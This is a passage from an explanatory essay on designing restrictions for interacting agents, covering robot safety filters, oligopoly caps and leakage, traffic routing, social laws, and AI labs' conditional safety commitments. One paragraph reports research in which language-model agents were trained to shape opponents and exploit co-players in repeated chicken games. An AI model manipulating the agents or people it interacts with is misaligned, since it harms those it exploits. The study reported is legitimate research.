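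Weights also take effect late. When the same robots have 10 metres to spare, the filter lets them close the gap at up to 10 m/s. If their planned speeds would close it at only 6 m/s, the filter changes neither speed, whatever the weights are. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) makes this point about robots in warehouse corridors that cross at a shared zone. Its central controller adds a penalty that depends on how the robots' accelerations compare. If the designer wants robot 1 to yield to robot 2, the penalty is lower when robot 1 accelerates less, so robot 1 starts to hold back before safety requires it. The designer sets a preference for each pair but doesn't fix the order in which the robots cross.

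They define a deadlock as a state in which every robot has stopped, every command is zero and no robot has cleared the unsafe region. They then derive conditions on the preferences and the robots' ordinary controllers that rule out deadlocks for any number of robots.

The controller may break the barrier condition, subject to a penalty, so that a command always exists. Rostomyan and colleagues prove that these breaches stay below a fixed size, and they enlarge the safety margin to absorb them. Raising the penalty can't remove the breaches entirely, because some come from the robots' limited braking. The guarantee requires all the robots to obey one controller, so it doesn't cover another company's robot that stops in the shared zone and waits.

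### Treating the other agent as an opponent

A designer who can't rely on another agent to do its share can plan for the worst it could do. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does this for continuous motion, much as the backward computation did for trains. It finds the states from which an opponent could force a failure. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the equation for motion in short time steps, which in slightly different notation is

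*V*(*x*) = min{*g*(*x*), max over *u* of [min over *w* of *V*(*x*′)]}.

Here *g* is the current safety margin and *x*′ is the next state. The agent chooses *u* to keep the margin large, and the opponent then chooses *w* to make it small. *V* is the largest margin that the agent can guarantee from then on, so the states where *V* is at least zero form the largest set from which it can stay safe.

In the example, suppose the first robot can reverse at up to 2 m/s and the second can advance at up to 3 m/s. When the first robot reverses at full speed, the second can still shrink the gap by 1 metre every second. Even a long gap would eventually close, so *V* is negative for every starting gap. If the first robot could reverse at 3 m/s, it could keep any gap it started with.

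Standard programs calculate *V* on a grid, and the work grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state (its dimensions). Two robots on a flat floor, each with two coordinates, a heading and a speed, need eight. With 100 grid points for each dimension, the grid has 10¹⁶ states. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) instead train a neural network to approximate the unsafe states, and bias it toward calling a state unsafe. They tested it on systems with up to 13 dimensions. At the same rate of missed dangers, it marked fewer states as unsafe than the methods they compared it with.

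Planning for the worst case can also bring a group of robots to a standstill. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of a filter that treated neighbours as worst-case moving obstacles. With 20 or 30 robots, fewer than 5 percent reached their goals, compared with about 90 percent or more when the robots shared the duty to give way. With 30 robots, the worst-case filters breached the safety distance less often, averaging 1.4 and 3.2 breaches per trial against 5.1 with shared duty, presumably in part because so many robots had stopped.

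*A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues, 2026) bases its barrier function on time instead of distance. The method calculates how soon another aircraft could hit the controlled aircraft if it tried to, assuming the controlled aircraft flies straight on, and keeps that time above a threshold. An aircraft that is close but flying away therefore counts as less dangerous than one that is further off and closing fast.

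In the simulations, eight aircraft flew between waypoints for 50,000 seconds, either without pursuers or with three that tried to hit them. The slow pursuers had 90 percent of the aircraft's top speed, and the fast ones had 150 percent. The table gives collisions per 100 seconds, and waypoints reached per aircraft per 100 seconds.

| Pursuers | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, distance filter | Collisions, time filter | Waypoints, distance filter | Waypoints, time filter |
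|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 0.034 | 0.012 | 0.677 | 1.99 |
| Slow | 5.10 | 0.240 | 0.100 | 1.31 | 2.41 |
| Fast | 6.69 | 5.08 | 2.54 | 0.656 | 1.27 |

Without a filter, the aircraft reached 2.19 waypoints in every case. The time filter therefore reduced their progress only slightly when nobody was chasing them, even though it treated every neighbour as a possible attacker.

The filter did not prevent all collisions, however, and collisions with fast pursuers were frequent. Barthel Sorensen and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the filter is safe against anything a pursuer can do, as long as a valid command always exists. The version they tested had to run in real time, so it assumed one style of pursuit and used a neural network to estimate the time to collision. Collisions could still happen if the network overestimated that time, the pursuer flew differently, or an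 aircraft near its turning limit had no valid command left.

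## Predict how the other agents will respond

A filter that prepares for the worst case gives up performance to guard against moves that the other agents may have no reason to make. A designer who knows what those agents want can try to predict their response instead:

1. Write down each agent's best response to every choice the others could make.
2. Impose the restriction by deleting the forbidden actions.
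3. Solve again for a joint action in which every agent is making its best remaining response.
4. Compare the outcome for each party, including people such as customers who have no move in the game.

### Two firms that choose quantities

Two firms make the same product at a cost of 12 per unit. Each decides how many units to make, and the price is 120 minus their total output. In *Socially Optimal Non-Discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, Oesterle and Sharon use these numbers to study limits on output.

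If the firms make *q*₁ and *q*₂ units, firm 1's profit is *q*₁(108 − *q*₁ − *q*₂). Expanding a little adds 108 − 2*q*₁ − *q*₂ per extra unit, so firm 1 should expand until that reaches zero. Its best response is therefore

*q*₁ = 54 − *q*₂/2,

and firm 2's is the same with the roles reversed. Only 36 units each satisfies both equations. The price is then 48, and each firm earns 36 on each of 36 units, or 1,296.

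If only firm 1 is capped at 27, perhaps because its factory pollutes a river, firm 2's best response rises to 40.5. Firm 1 would then prefer to produce 33.75, but the cap keeps it at 27. Firm 1 has cut 9 units and firm 2 has added 4.5, which offsets half the cut. Firm 1's profit falls to 1,093.5 and firm 2's rises to 1,640.25.

If the regulator wants total output to fall by 9, it must cap firm 1 at 18, which cuts firm 1's output by twice that amount. Closing firm 1 altogether reduces the total by only 18, because firm 2 then makes 54, so no limit on firm 1 alone can bring the total below 54.

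Leakage would still be one half with figures other than 120 and 12, provided the demand curve is a straight line, unit costs are constant and there is only one rival. With *n* identical rivals the leakage is *n*/(*n* + 1), so nine rivals would replace 90 percent of firm 1's cut. Leakage is lower if the rivals' unit costs rise as they expand, and zero if their factories are already at capacity. It can also exceed 100 percent, as it did at the crossing, where the second vehicle added five times as many entries as the ban on the first removed.

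| Restriction | Firm 1 makes | Firm 2 makes | Price | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 36 | 48 | 1,296 | 1,296 |
| Firm 1 at most 27 | 27 | 40.5 | 52.5 | 1,093.5 | 1,640.25 |
| Both at most 27 | 27 | 27 | 66 | 1,458 | 1,458 |
| Firm 1 at least 54 | 54 | 27 | 39 | 1,458 | 729 |
| Both at least 54 | 54 | 54 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Capping both firms at 27 stops the leakage, and both earn more than they did with no restriction. Oesterle and Sharon give this as an example of a limit that benefits every player, but they count only the firms as players. Customers, who now pay 66 instead of 48, would probably see the cap as a government-approved cartel.

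### When losing options helps

The fourth row of the table shows a minimum instead of a cap. When a rule forces firm 1 to make at least 54 units, firm 2's best response drops to 27 and firm 1 earns 1,458. Firm 1 can no longer choose the 36 units it used to make, but it earns 162 more than before. Economists call a firm in this position a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed markets in which one firm moves first.

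Firm 1 could not get the same result just by announcing that it would make 54. If firm 2 believed the announcement and made 27, firm 1's best response would be to make 40.5 and earn 1,640.25. Firm 2 can do this calculation too, so it has no reason to believe the announcement unless something holds firm 1 to it.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes the general paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Once the seller sees the bet, she knows she cannot get a higher price, so she can take $16,000 or leave it.

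The commitment has to be visible and hard to undo. Schelling notes that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. Restrictions imposed from outside often work better. A government's negotiators can hold firm when a law limits what they may concede and the legislature clearly won't meet in time to change it.

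Both sides can also commit at once. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, each of whom signs a binding final offer before the other's arrives. If the offers are incompatible, there is no sale. In the two-firm example, a rule that forces both firms to make 54 units drives the price down to cost, so neither makes a profit. At the crossing, two vehicles that both commit to going will crash.

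### Two firms that choose prices

A restriction can also pull the other agents in the same direction. Suppose the firms sell similar but not identical products and choose prices instead of quantities. Each sells 12 − 2(own price) + (rival's price) units and has no costs. If the prices are *p*₁ and *p*₂, firm 1's profit is *p*₁(12 − 2*p*₁ + *p*₂), and the same method as before gives its best response,

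*p*₁ = 3 + *p*₂/4.

| Restriction | Firm 1 charges | Firm 2 charges | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Firm 1 at most 3 | 3 | 3.75 | 29.25 | 28.13 |
| Firm 1 at least 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.10 | 32.12 | 33.62 |

When firm 1's price is capped at 3, firm 2 cuts its own price to 3.75 to keep some of its customers, a cut a quarter the size of firm 1's. Firm 2 also loses more than firm 1 does, whereas in the quantity game it profited from its rival's cap. A minimum price of 4.40 makes both firms better off at their customers' expense, and firm 2 gains more than firm 1.

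### Strategic substitutes and complements

Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer drew the distinction behind these two results in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983; journal version 1985). They call a higher quantity or a lower price "more aggressive" play. Firms' products are strategic substitutes if more aggressive play by one firm makes further aggression less profitable for the other, and strategic complements if it makes further aggression more profitable.

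In the quantity game, each extra unit that firm 2 makes reduces firm 1's gain from expanding by 1, so the outputs are substitutes and firm 1 produces less. In the price game, a price cut by firm 2 makes a cut more attractive to firm 1, so the prices are complements. The slope of the best response also distinguishes the two cases. It is −1/2 for quantities, which gives leakage of one half, and +1/4 for prices, which gives a spread of one quarter.

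Bulow and colleagues point out that other firms can either offset a restriction or move in the same direction, whether they compete on quantity or price. For example, firms' quantities can be strategic complements if demand has constant elasticity, meaning that a 1 percent price rise always loses the same percentage of sales. The designer therefore has to estimate how the other agent's incentives change, rather than infer its response from the type of decision it makes.

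A restriction can also affect a second market. If firm 1's marginal cost rises with its total output, a cap on its home sales makes the next unit for export cheaper to produce. The firm will then sell more abroad, and its foreign rivals will cut back if outputs are substitutes there. A regulator who measured only the home market would miss these effects.

### Banning one action in a three-action game

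Oesterle and Sharon also discuss a small game based on Braess's paradox, in which closing a road can shorten everyone's journey. Two players each choose *a*, *b* or *c*, and the payoffs don't depend on which player is which.

| Choices | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Both choose *b* | 1 each |
| Only one chooses *b* | 5 for that player, 0 for the other |
| One chooses *a* and the other *c* | 2 each |
| Both choose *a*, or both choose *c* | 0 each |

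Action *b* is the best response whatever the other player chooses. Against *a* or *c* it yields 5, while the alternatives yield 0 and 2, and against *b* it yields 1 instead of 0. Both players therefore choose *b* and get 1 each.

If a rule bans *b* for both players, the pure equilibria are (*a*, *c*) and (*c*, *a*), and each player gets 2. If it bans *b* for player 1 only, player 2 keeps playing *b* and gets 5, while player 1 gets 0 whichever action it picks. Player 1 is worse off even though player 2 hasn't changed its action. A designer who cared only about the total would prefer the one-sided ban, since 5 is more than 4, but player 1 is very unlikely to agree to it.

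The general ban also has a weakness, because the players now need to choose different actions and the rule doesn't specify who should take *a*. If each picks at random with equal odds, they match half the time and get nothing when they do, so they average 1, the same as before the ban. This is also an equilibrium, because *a* and *c* each yield 1 on average against a player who randomizes equally. The designer could avoid this outcome by permitting only *a* to one player and only *c* to the other, which guarantees 2 each.

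### Limits that depend on what the others do

So far, each rule has left an agent the same options whatever the others did. Under many limits, such as the pollution limit that two factories shared, what one agent does changes what the others are allowed to do.

Gérard Debreu extended Nash equilibrium to such cases in *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (1952). *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2015) illustrates the extension with a supermarket shopper who must stay within her budget. What she can afford depends on her wages and on prices, and so on what her employer and everyone else in the economy do. A generalised Nash equilibrium is the same idea as the constrained equilibrium between the factories. No agent could do better by switching to another action that the others' choices allow.

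There are often many such equilibria. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (Pustilnik and Borrelli, 2025) uses a standard example that can be read as two users sharing a data link with a capacity of 1. The first user wants all of it and the second wants half. If they use *x* and *y*, their losses are (*x* − 1)² and (*y* − ½)², and *x* + *y* may not exceed 1.

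Suppose the first user uses 0.8 and the second 0.2. Both would like more, but neither may take more while the other keeps its share, so this is an equilibrium. Every other division of the full capacity between (1, 0) and (½, ½) is also an equilibrium. The result would be (1, 0) if the first user could choose first, since it would take everything it wants and leave the second with nothing, and (½, ½) if the second user could choose first.

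The prediction therefore fixes the total at 1 but leaves the split between the users almost entirely open. Analysts usually narrow it down with the normalised equilibrium that Rosen (1965) studied in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. In effect, every agent faces the same penalty per unit of shared capacity it uses. With a penalty of ½ per unit, the first user minimizes (*x* − 1)² + *x*/2 and chooses ¾, while the second chooses ¼. These choices exactly fill the link, and each user gives up a quarter of a unit.

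*Computing normalized Nash equilibria for generalized Nash games with nonconvex players* (2025) notes that this solution is often easier to find numerically. Pustilnik and Borrelli report that it is now so standard that many papers use it without stating the assumption. But a shared limit does not make agents behave as if they faced equal prices unless someone actually charges them those prices.

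The normalised equilibrium can give odd results, as in their racing example. Car 1 is alone in its lane. Car 2 is in the other lane behind car 3, which wants to help car 1 beat car 2. All three cars also want to save effort, and car 2 is not allowed to end up ahead of car 3. Car 3 could stay at position 0.75, which would hold car 2 there while car 1 reached 1 and won. But in the normalised equilibrium, car 3 drives forward to 1.125 and car 2 follows it to the same point, so car 2 beats car 1.

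This is an equilibrium because the limit binds both cars. If car 2 is going to 1.125, car 3 is not permitted to stop any earlier, so a rule against car 2 hitting the car in front also forces car 3 to get out of the way. Every common position from 0.75 to 1.125 is also an equilibrium, including the one where car 3 stays still. A designer who models a shared limit should check whether both agents actually have a duty to obey it, because this small choice changed the winner.

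### When no equilibrium exists

Debreu's theorem guarantees an equilibrium under certain conditions, one of which is that every agent always has a permitted action. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, object that this condition often fails in practice, because some agents' violations can leave others with no permitted action. For example, suppose two factories share an emissions limit of 10 units, and one must emit at least 2 to keep its furnace lit. If the other emits 9, the first has no permitted action.

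Rosen's theorem for shared limits does not need that condition, but it requires that whenever two joint actions are permitted, every weighted average of them is also permitted. The limit of one expected crash per 100 meetings at the crossing does not meet this requirement. Under this limit, either vehicle may always go if the other goes only 1 percent of the time. In the average of these two arrangements, both vehicles go about half the time and crash in about a quarter of meetings.

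Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that an equilibrium exists without either condition. Their proof requires that all agents face the same constraints, that each agent's payoff and constraints be concave in its own action, and that an agent at a limit always be able to move away from it. When agents face different constraints, an equilibrium may not exist. In an extreme case, firm 1 must make at least one unit more than firm 2, and firm 2 must make at least one unit more than firm 1.

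They also show how agents could reach an equilibrium in potential games, where one function tracks every agent's gains. Each agent improves its own payoff in small steps, with a penalty that grows without bound as the agents approach the shared limit. The agents don't need to communicate, but they must start from a permitted joint action, and finding one can be computationally intractable. Halving the tolerated error may take about eight times as many steps.

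### Several equilibria

Oesterle and Sharon warn that when a rule removes an equilibrium, the new one may not be next to the old one, and there may be none. In the quantity game, forbidding both firms to make more than 33 but fewer than 39 units removes the old equilibrium of 36 each. The best permitted response to 33 is now 39, and the best to 39 is 33, so one firm makes 33 and earns 1,188 while the other makes 39 and earns 1,404. The total is still 72, but the firms now earn different amounts even though the rule treats them identically.

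When a restriction leaves several equilibria, Oesterle and Sharon judge it by the worst one, since the designer can't choose which one the players reach. That is sensible, but their method considers only pure equilibria. The general ban on *b* raises the players' worst-case combined payoff from 2 to 4 if only pure equilibria count, but leaves it at 2 if the equilibrium in which players randomize is included.

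Sometimes a designer can show that a restriction helps without predicting which equilibrium the agents will play. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change that leaves all players at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. Suppose each driver at the crossing can also sound a horn, which raises their own payoff by 0.5 and lowers the other driver's by 1.5. Both will always sound it, which lowers each driver's payoff by 1 in every outcome. Banning both horns reverses that loss and leaves the rest of the game unchanged. Each driver is then better off by 1, even if they wait, go and crash as often as before.

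The argument needs two assumptions about how people play. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the first, that removing an action which is always worse than another doesn't affect play. The second is that the drivers treat two games alike when the payoffs differ only by a constant. Both seem mild, though a driver who relied on the other's horn to know when to wait would violate them. The approach also doesn't help with the general ban on *b*, because the remaining game is not a better copy of the old one.

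### Restrictions that the others cannot see

The predictions so far assume that everyone knows about the restriction. If firm 2 doesn't know that firm 1 has a cap of 27, it keeps making 36 and doesn't offset any of firm 1's cut. The price rises to 57, and firm 1 earns 1,215 instead of the 1,093.5 it earns when firm 2 knows. Firm 2 will soon find out, though, because it can subtract its own output and the price from 120 to work out that firm 1 made 27.

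A hidden minimum does much more harm. If firm 1 must make 54 and firm 2 still makes 36, the price falls to 30 and the firms earn 972 and 648, so both are worse off. Firm 1 benefited from its minimum only because firm 2 knew about it and produced less.

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) shows that the advantage of moving first can disappear if the second mover is even slightly unsure what the first mover did. Suppose no rule binds firm 1, but it makes its output before firm 2 decides, and firm 2 gets a report of that output that is occasionally wrong. If firm 2 is certain that firm 1 plans to make 54, it will dismiss a report of any other number as a mistake and make 27 regardless. Firm 1 would then do better to make 40.5, so the plan to make 54 is not an equilibrium. If neither firm randomizes, the only equilibrium is for each to make 36, as they would if they chose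 at the same time.

A reply, *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that this conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the leader's outcome. A designer is safer publishing the rule and letting others verify that it binds. Firm 2 can then rely on the rule without an accurate report of what firm 1 made.

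### Agents that do not best-respond

Agents can reach an equilibrium by adjusting to each other, even if they don't calculate it. Suppose two firms start at 20 units each, and every month each makes the best response to the other's last output. Each firm then produces 44, 32, 38, 35 and 36.5 units, approaching the equilibrium of 36. With a third identical firm, the same rule never reaches the equilibrium of 27, because all three firms alternate between 20 and 34. Rosen showed that play does settle in a broad class of games if every player adjusts gradually, so the speed of adjustment matters as well as the payoffs.

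Learning programs are harder to predict. Oesterle and Sharon acknowledge that Nash equilibria don't always match what reinforcement learners do in experiments. Some agents also choose actions for their effect on what others learn. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes language-model agents trained to do this in repeated games, including chicken, which resembles the crossing. The trained agents exploited co-players that initially swerved about 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time, and the co-players that initially swerved more ended up worse off. A best-response calculation for a single meeting would miss this, because an agent may accept a loss now to teach the other to give way.

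The number of actions a restriction removes is also an unreliable guide to its effect. A cap of 40 on firm 1 removes most of its possible outputs but changes nothing, since it was making 36 anyway. The narrow ban on outputs between 33 and 39 changed both firms' profits. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found a similar pattern in versions of Leduc, a simplified poker game. An adversary that learned which of a player's actions to remove did up to 4.8 times as much damage as random removal on a comparable scale. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when one side loses actions partway through training, its play can collapse because the other side learns to take advantage.

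Poker researchers can use the restricted Nash response to exploit a model of an opponent while limiting losses if the model is wrong. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes the method, which treats the opponent as following the model with probability *p* and playing freely otherwise. When *p* is 1, the agent relies on the model completely and can lose badly if the model is wrong. Setting *p* to 0 produces an ordinary equilibrium strategy, which is safe in a zero-sum game but passes up gains against a weak opponent.

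A regulator can hedge in a similar way. Suppose total output in the quantity game must not exceed 65. If firm 2 keeps making 36 out of habit, a cap of 29 on firm 1 is enough. If firm 2 switches to its best response, the cap has to be 22. The stricter cap works in both cases but reduces firm 1's profit more, so a regulator who could revise the rule quickly might start at 29 and watch what firm 2 does.

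## Choose whom to restrict and how tightly

A regulator who can limit only firm 1 just has to decide how tight to set the cap. Many designers can also choose whom to restrict: one agent, a share of the agents, or everyone. Restricting one agent is usually easiest, but the others may offset the effect. Restricting everyone leaves no unrestricted agents to do so, but few authorities have power over everyone, and the limit also binds agents who were doing no harm.

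### Two roads and a quarter of the drivers

Traffic researchers often start from an example by the economist Arthur Pigou. Drivers choose between a wide road, which always takes an hour, and a narrow one, which slows down as it fills. The narrow road takes half an hour if half the drivers use it and an hour if all of them do.

The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so selfish drivers all take it and spend an hour each. If a fraction *x* took it and the rest used the wide road, the average travel time would be *x*² + (1 − *x*), which is lowest at *x* = ½, where it equals 0.75 hours.

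Suppose a city controls some of the drivers and sends them down the wide road.

| Share the city controls | Their journey | Everyone else's journey | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 10% | 1 hour | 0.9 hours | 0.91 hours |
| 25% | 1 hour | 0.75 hours | 0.8125 hours |
| 50% | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 0.75 hours |

Controlling a quarter of the drivers achieves three quarters of the possible time saving. But the controlled drivers still spend an hour on the road while everyone else saves 15 minutes, and any controlled driver could arrive sooner by disobeying.

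If the city had power over all the drivers, it could share the burden by letting cars with odd and even number plates use the narrow road on alternate days. Each driver would then spend an hour one day and half an hour the next, as long as nobody bought a second car to get around the rule.

There was no leakage in this example because the uncontrolled drivers were already on the narrow road. If the wide road takes 0.8 hours instead of 1, 80% of selfish drivers take the narrow road and 20% take the wide one, and both roads take 0.8 hours. When the city sends a fifth of all drivers down the wide road, the selfish drivers who were using it move to the narrow one, so travel times stay the same. Controlling another fifth cuts the average travel time to 0.68 hours. A small pilot scheme could therefore have no effect even though a larger one would work.

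### What partial control can guarantee

In *Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies* (2001), Tim Roughgarden worked out what controlling a share of the drivers can guarantee when several parallel roads connect two places. His strategy starts from the best overall assignment of drivers to roads. It then sends controlled drivers to the slowest road in that assignment until it has its planned traffic, then to the next slowest, and so on.

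If the city controls a share *α* of the drivers, the average journey time is at most 1/*α* times the best possible, however traffic affects each road. If each road's travel time rises linearly with traffic, the limit is 4/(3 + *α*). With a quarter of the drivers, these limits are 4 and about 1.23. In the two-road example, the ratio is lower, at 1.08.

The guarantee doesn't hold for every road network. In *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (2010), Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer constructed networks in which the result gets worse relative to the optimum as the network grows, whichever routes the controlled drivers take.

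A simpler strategy called SCALE spreads the controlled drivers over the roads in the same proportions as the best overall assignment. With a quarter of the drivers controlled in Pigou's example, it sends half of them down each road. The average travel time is 0.89 hours instead of 0.8125, but some of the controlled drivers get the faster road. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) extends SCALE to networks that driverless cars share with human drivers. It proves a tighter limit on the harm from selfish routing, but only for roads where travel time rises linearly with traffic.

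The city also needs drivers who will do as it asks. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) describes the controlled share of travellers as those who comply with a central authority's advice. Driverless fleets would presumably comply more reliably, but they belong to companies with their own aims.

*Bounding the Inefficiency of Route Control in Intelligent Transport Systems* (2021) studies traffic divided among such operators, each minimizing its own vehicles' travel time. In Pigou's example, a single operator controlling all the vehicles splits them evenly between the two roads, because each vehicle it adds to the narrow road slows its other vehicles there. With *n* equal operators, the fraction of vehicles on the narrow road is *n*/(*n* + 1). The average travel time is 0.78 hours with two operators, 0.8125 with three and 0.92 with ten.

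Three selfish fleets therefore do as well as a city that commands a quarter of the drivers. But if only one fleet is restricted, the others offset part of the change. With two equal fleets, if one moves ten more vehicles to the wide road, the other puts five more on the narrow one, so the leakage is one half, as it was between the two firms.

### Searching for one rule for everyone

Oesterle and Sharon consider only rules that are the same for every player. They argue that treating players differently raises ethical problems, and that it may be impossible when the designer can't tell the players apart. Separate rules would also make the problem trivial, since the designer could dictate the result by allowing each player only one action.

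Their program, the Socially Optimal Action-Space Restrictor (SOAR), looks for the rule with the best worst equilibrium:

1. Start with every action permitted, and find the equilibrium with the lowest total payoff.
2. For each action that a player uses in that equilibrium, create a new rule that also bans that action and a small interval around it.
3. Treat each new rule in the same way, until no actions are left to ban.
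4. Choose the rule whose worst equilibrium has the highest total payoff.

The second step avoids most of the computation by letting the program ignore any rule that bans only actions nobody uses in the worst equilibrium. Each player's action in that equilibrium was the best reply among all the options, so it is still the best among those that remain. The equilibrium therefore survives, and the rule can't raise the minimum.

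Oesterle and Sharon prove that SOAR finds a best rule if three conditions hold: the intervals are small enough, every restricted game has an equilibrium, and the program can always find the worst equilibrium. They tested SOAR on two-firm games with output ranges from 10 to 200. The number of rules it had to examine grew with the square of the range, although it could have grown exponentially.

In the two-firm game, where each firm can make up to 108 units, the best rule bans outputs between 27 and 54. The ban covers a quarter of the range and raises the firms' joint profit by 12.5 percent, from 2,592 to 2,916. Each firm makes 27 units, as it would under a cap of 27, but the cap would ban three quarters of the range.

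The gap works because it rules out small increases. A firm whose rival makes 27 would earn the most by making 40.5, but the nearest permitted outputs are 27 and 54, and both earn it 1,458. This ban therefore leaves a second equilibrium, in which one firm makes 54, the other makes 27, and they earn only 2,187 together. The designer has to extend the ban slightly, for instance to 55, so that jumping over it is less profitable than staying at 27.

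Even a tight rule may bring only a small gain. Oesterle and Sharon also tested a version of Braess's paradox in which two players choose how much of their traffic to send by a selfish route. By their formulas, the improvement peaks at about 6 percent, where the best rule bans almost every action.

### The best rule was a cartel

The two firms together make 54 units under SOAR's rule, the same number a monopolist would make. The objective left out customers, as it did with the cap of 27. The next table adds consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay.

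| Rule for both firms | Price | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 2,592 | 2,592 | 5,184 |
| No output between 27 and 55 | 66 | 2,916 | 1,458 | 4,374 |
| At least 54 each | 12 | 0 | 5,832 | 5,832 |

The firms gain 324 from the ban, and their customers lose 1,134. A designer who counted both would want to set a minimum output instead of banning expansion, though firms that earned nothing would probably leave the market.

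If each unit did more than 45 of damage to people downriver, total welfare would be higher under the ban than with no rule, even after counting the customers' losses. Whether a joint limit is a cartel or a safety measure can therefore depend on the size of a harm that neither firm records in its accounts.

SOAR's proofs hold for any objective, so a designer could include customers' interests in it. Other limits are harder to remove. The designer must know every player's payoffs in advance, and the program handles only actions that lie along a single line. Oesterle and Sharon also say that a uniform rule is unlikely to be enough when the players need to do different things, as the ban on *b* showed. For situations that change over time, they suggest learning a policy that picks a rule for each state.

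In *RAISE the Bar* (2024), Oesterle and other colleagues restrict drivers' actions to try to improve equity as well as total welfare. In the related *Social Optimization in Noncooperative Games under Central Regulation* (2025), a regulator adjusts the players' costs instead of removing their actions.

### Social laws

SOAR evaluates a rule by its equilibrium, so it requires the players' payoffs. *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, 1995) uses a criterion that doesn't depend on payoffs. A social law bans certain actions in certain states, and the designer fixes it before the agents start. The designer also lists the states that agents may need to travel between. The law is useful if every agent can get from any of these states to any other without breaking it, whatever lawful actions the others take.

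A vehicle at the crossing could not get across safely on its own if traffic on the other road never stopped. Suppose crossing takes less than a second, and a law lets vehicles on one road enter only in even-numbered seconds and vehicles on the other only in odd-numbered seconds. Every vehicle can then cross safely without signals or knowledge of other drivers' plans. A law that kept vehicles on both roads waiting would be just as safe, but nobody could cross.

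Shoham and Tennenholtz's main example is a group of robots on a square grid. One law makes every robot follow the same circuit through all the cells, moving at every step. The robots never collide, and each eventually reaches its destination. But on a 10 × 10 grid, a robot whose target is the cell just behind it must travel 99 steps. A more elaborate law in the same paper shortens the journeys.

Finding a useful law is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. An agent with 10 states and 3 actions in each has 30 state–action pairs. The law can ban or permit each pair, so that agent alone has over a billion possible laws. Checking a proposed law is much easier if it comes with a plan for each journey. Shoham and Tennenholtz identify special cases that a computer can solve quickly.

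In *Choosing Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems* (2000), Fitoussi and Tennenholtz look for minimal laws, which would become useless if the designer dropped any of their bans. There can be several such laws for the same problem. For example, swapping the odd and even seconds at the crossing gives another law that works equally well, but permitting everything that either law permits would bring the crashes back.

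When only some agents comply, a road tolerance can still help, but a social law may not. If a tenth of Pigou's drivers use the wide road, everyone else's journey takes a tenth less time. At the crossing, compliance by drivers on one road protects nobody if drivers on the other ignore the odd and even seconds.

### AI developers' promises about each other

Companies that build the most capable AI models face the same choice about whom to restrict. Most have published policies that limit what they will train or release, and some of those limits depend on what their rivals do.

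Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first such policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. That promise did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what the company recommends for the whole industry, and says Anthropic cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

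An appendix lists commitments that depend on competitors. They concern highly capable models, roughly those that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
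| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed to do so |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. The company's baseline plans still apply then, but the temptation to hurry is also strongest. If every developer made only the promise in the middle row, they could all race with poor protections without breaking it, just as two drivers who each promised to wait if the other waited could both go. The promises also depend on Anthropic's judgement of its rivals, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information. Anthropic kept the appendix in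 its July 2026 revision.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

### Why Anthropic changed its promise

The February policy describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this has not happened yet.

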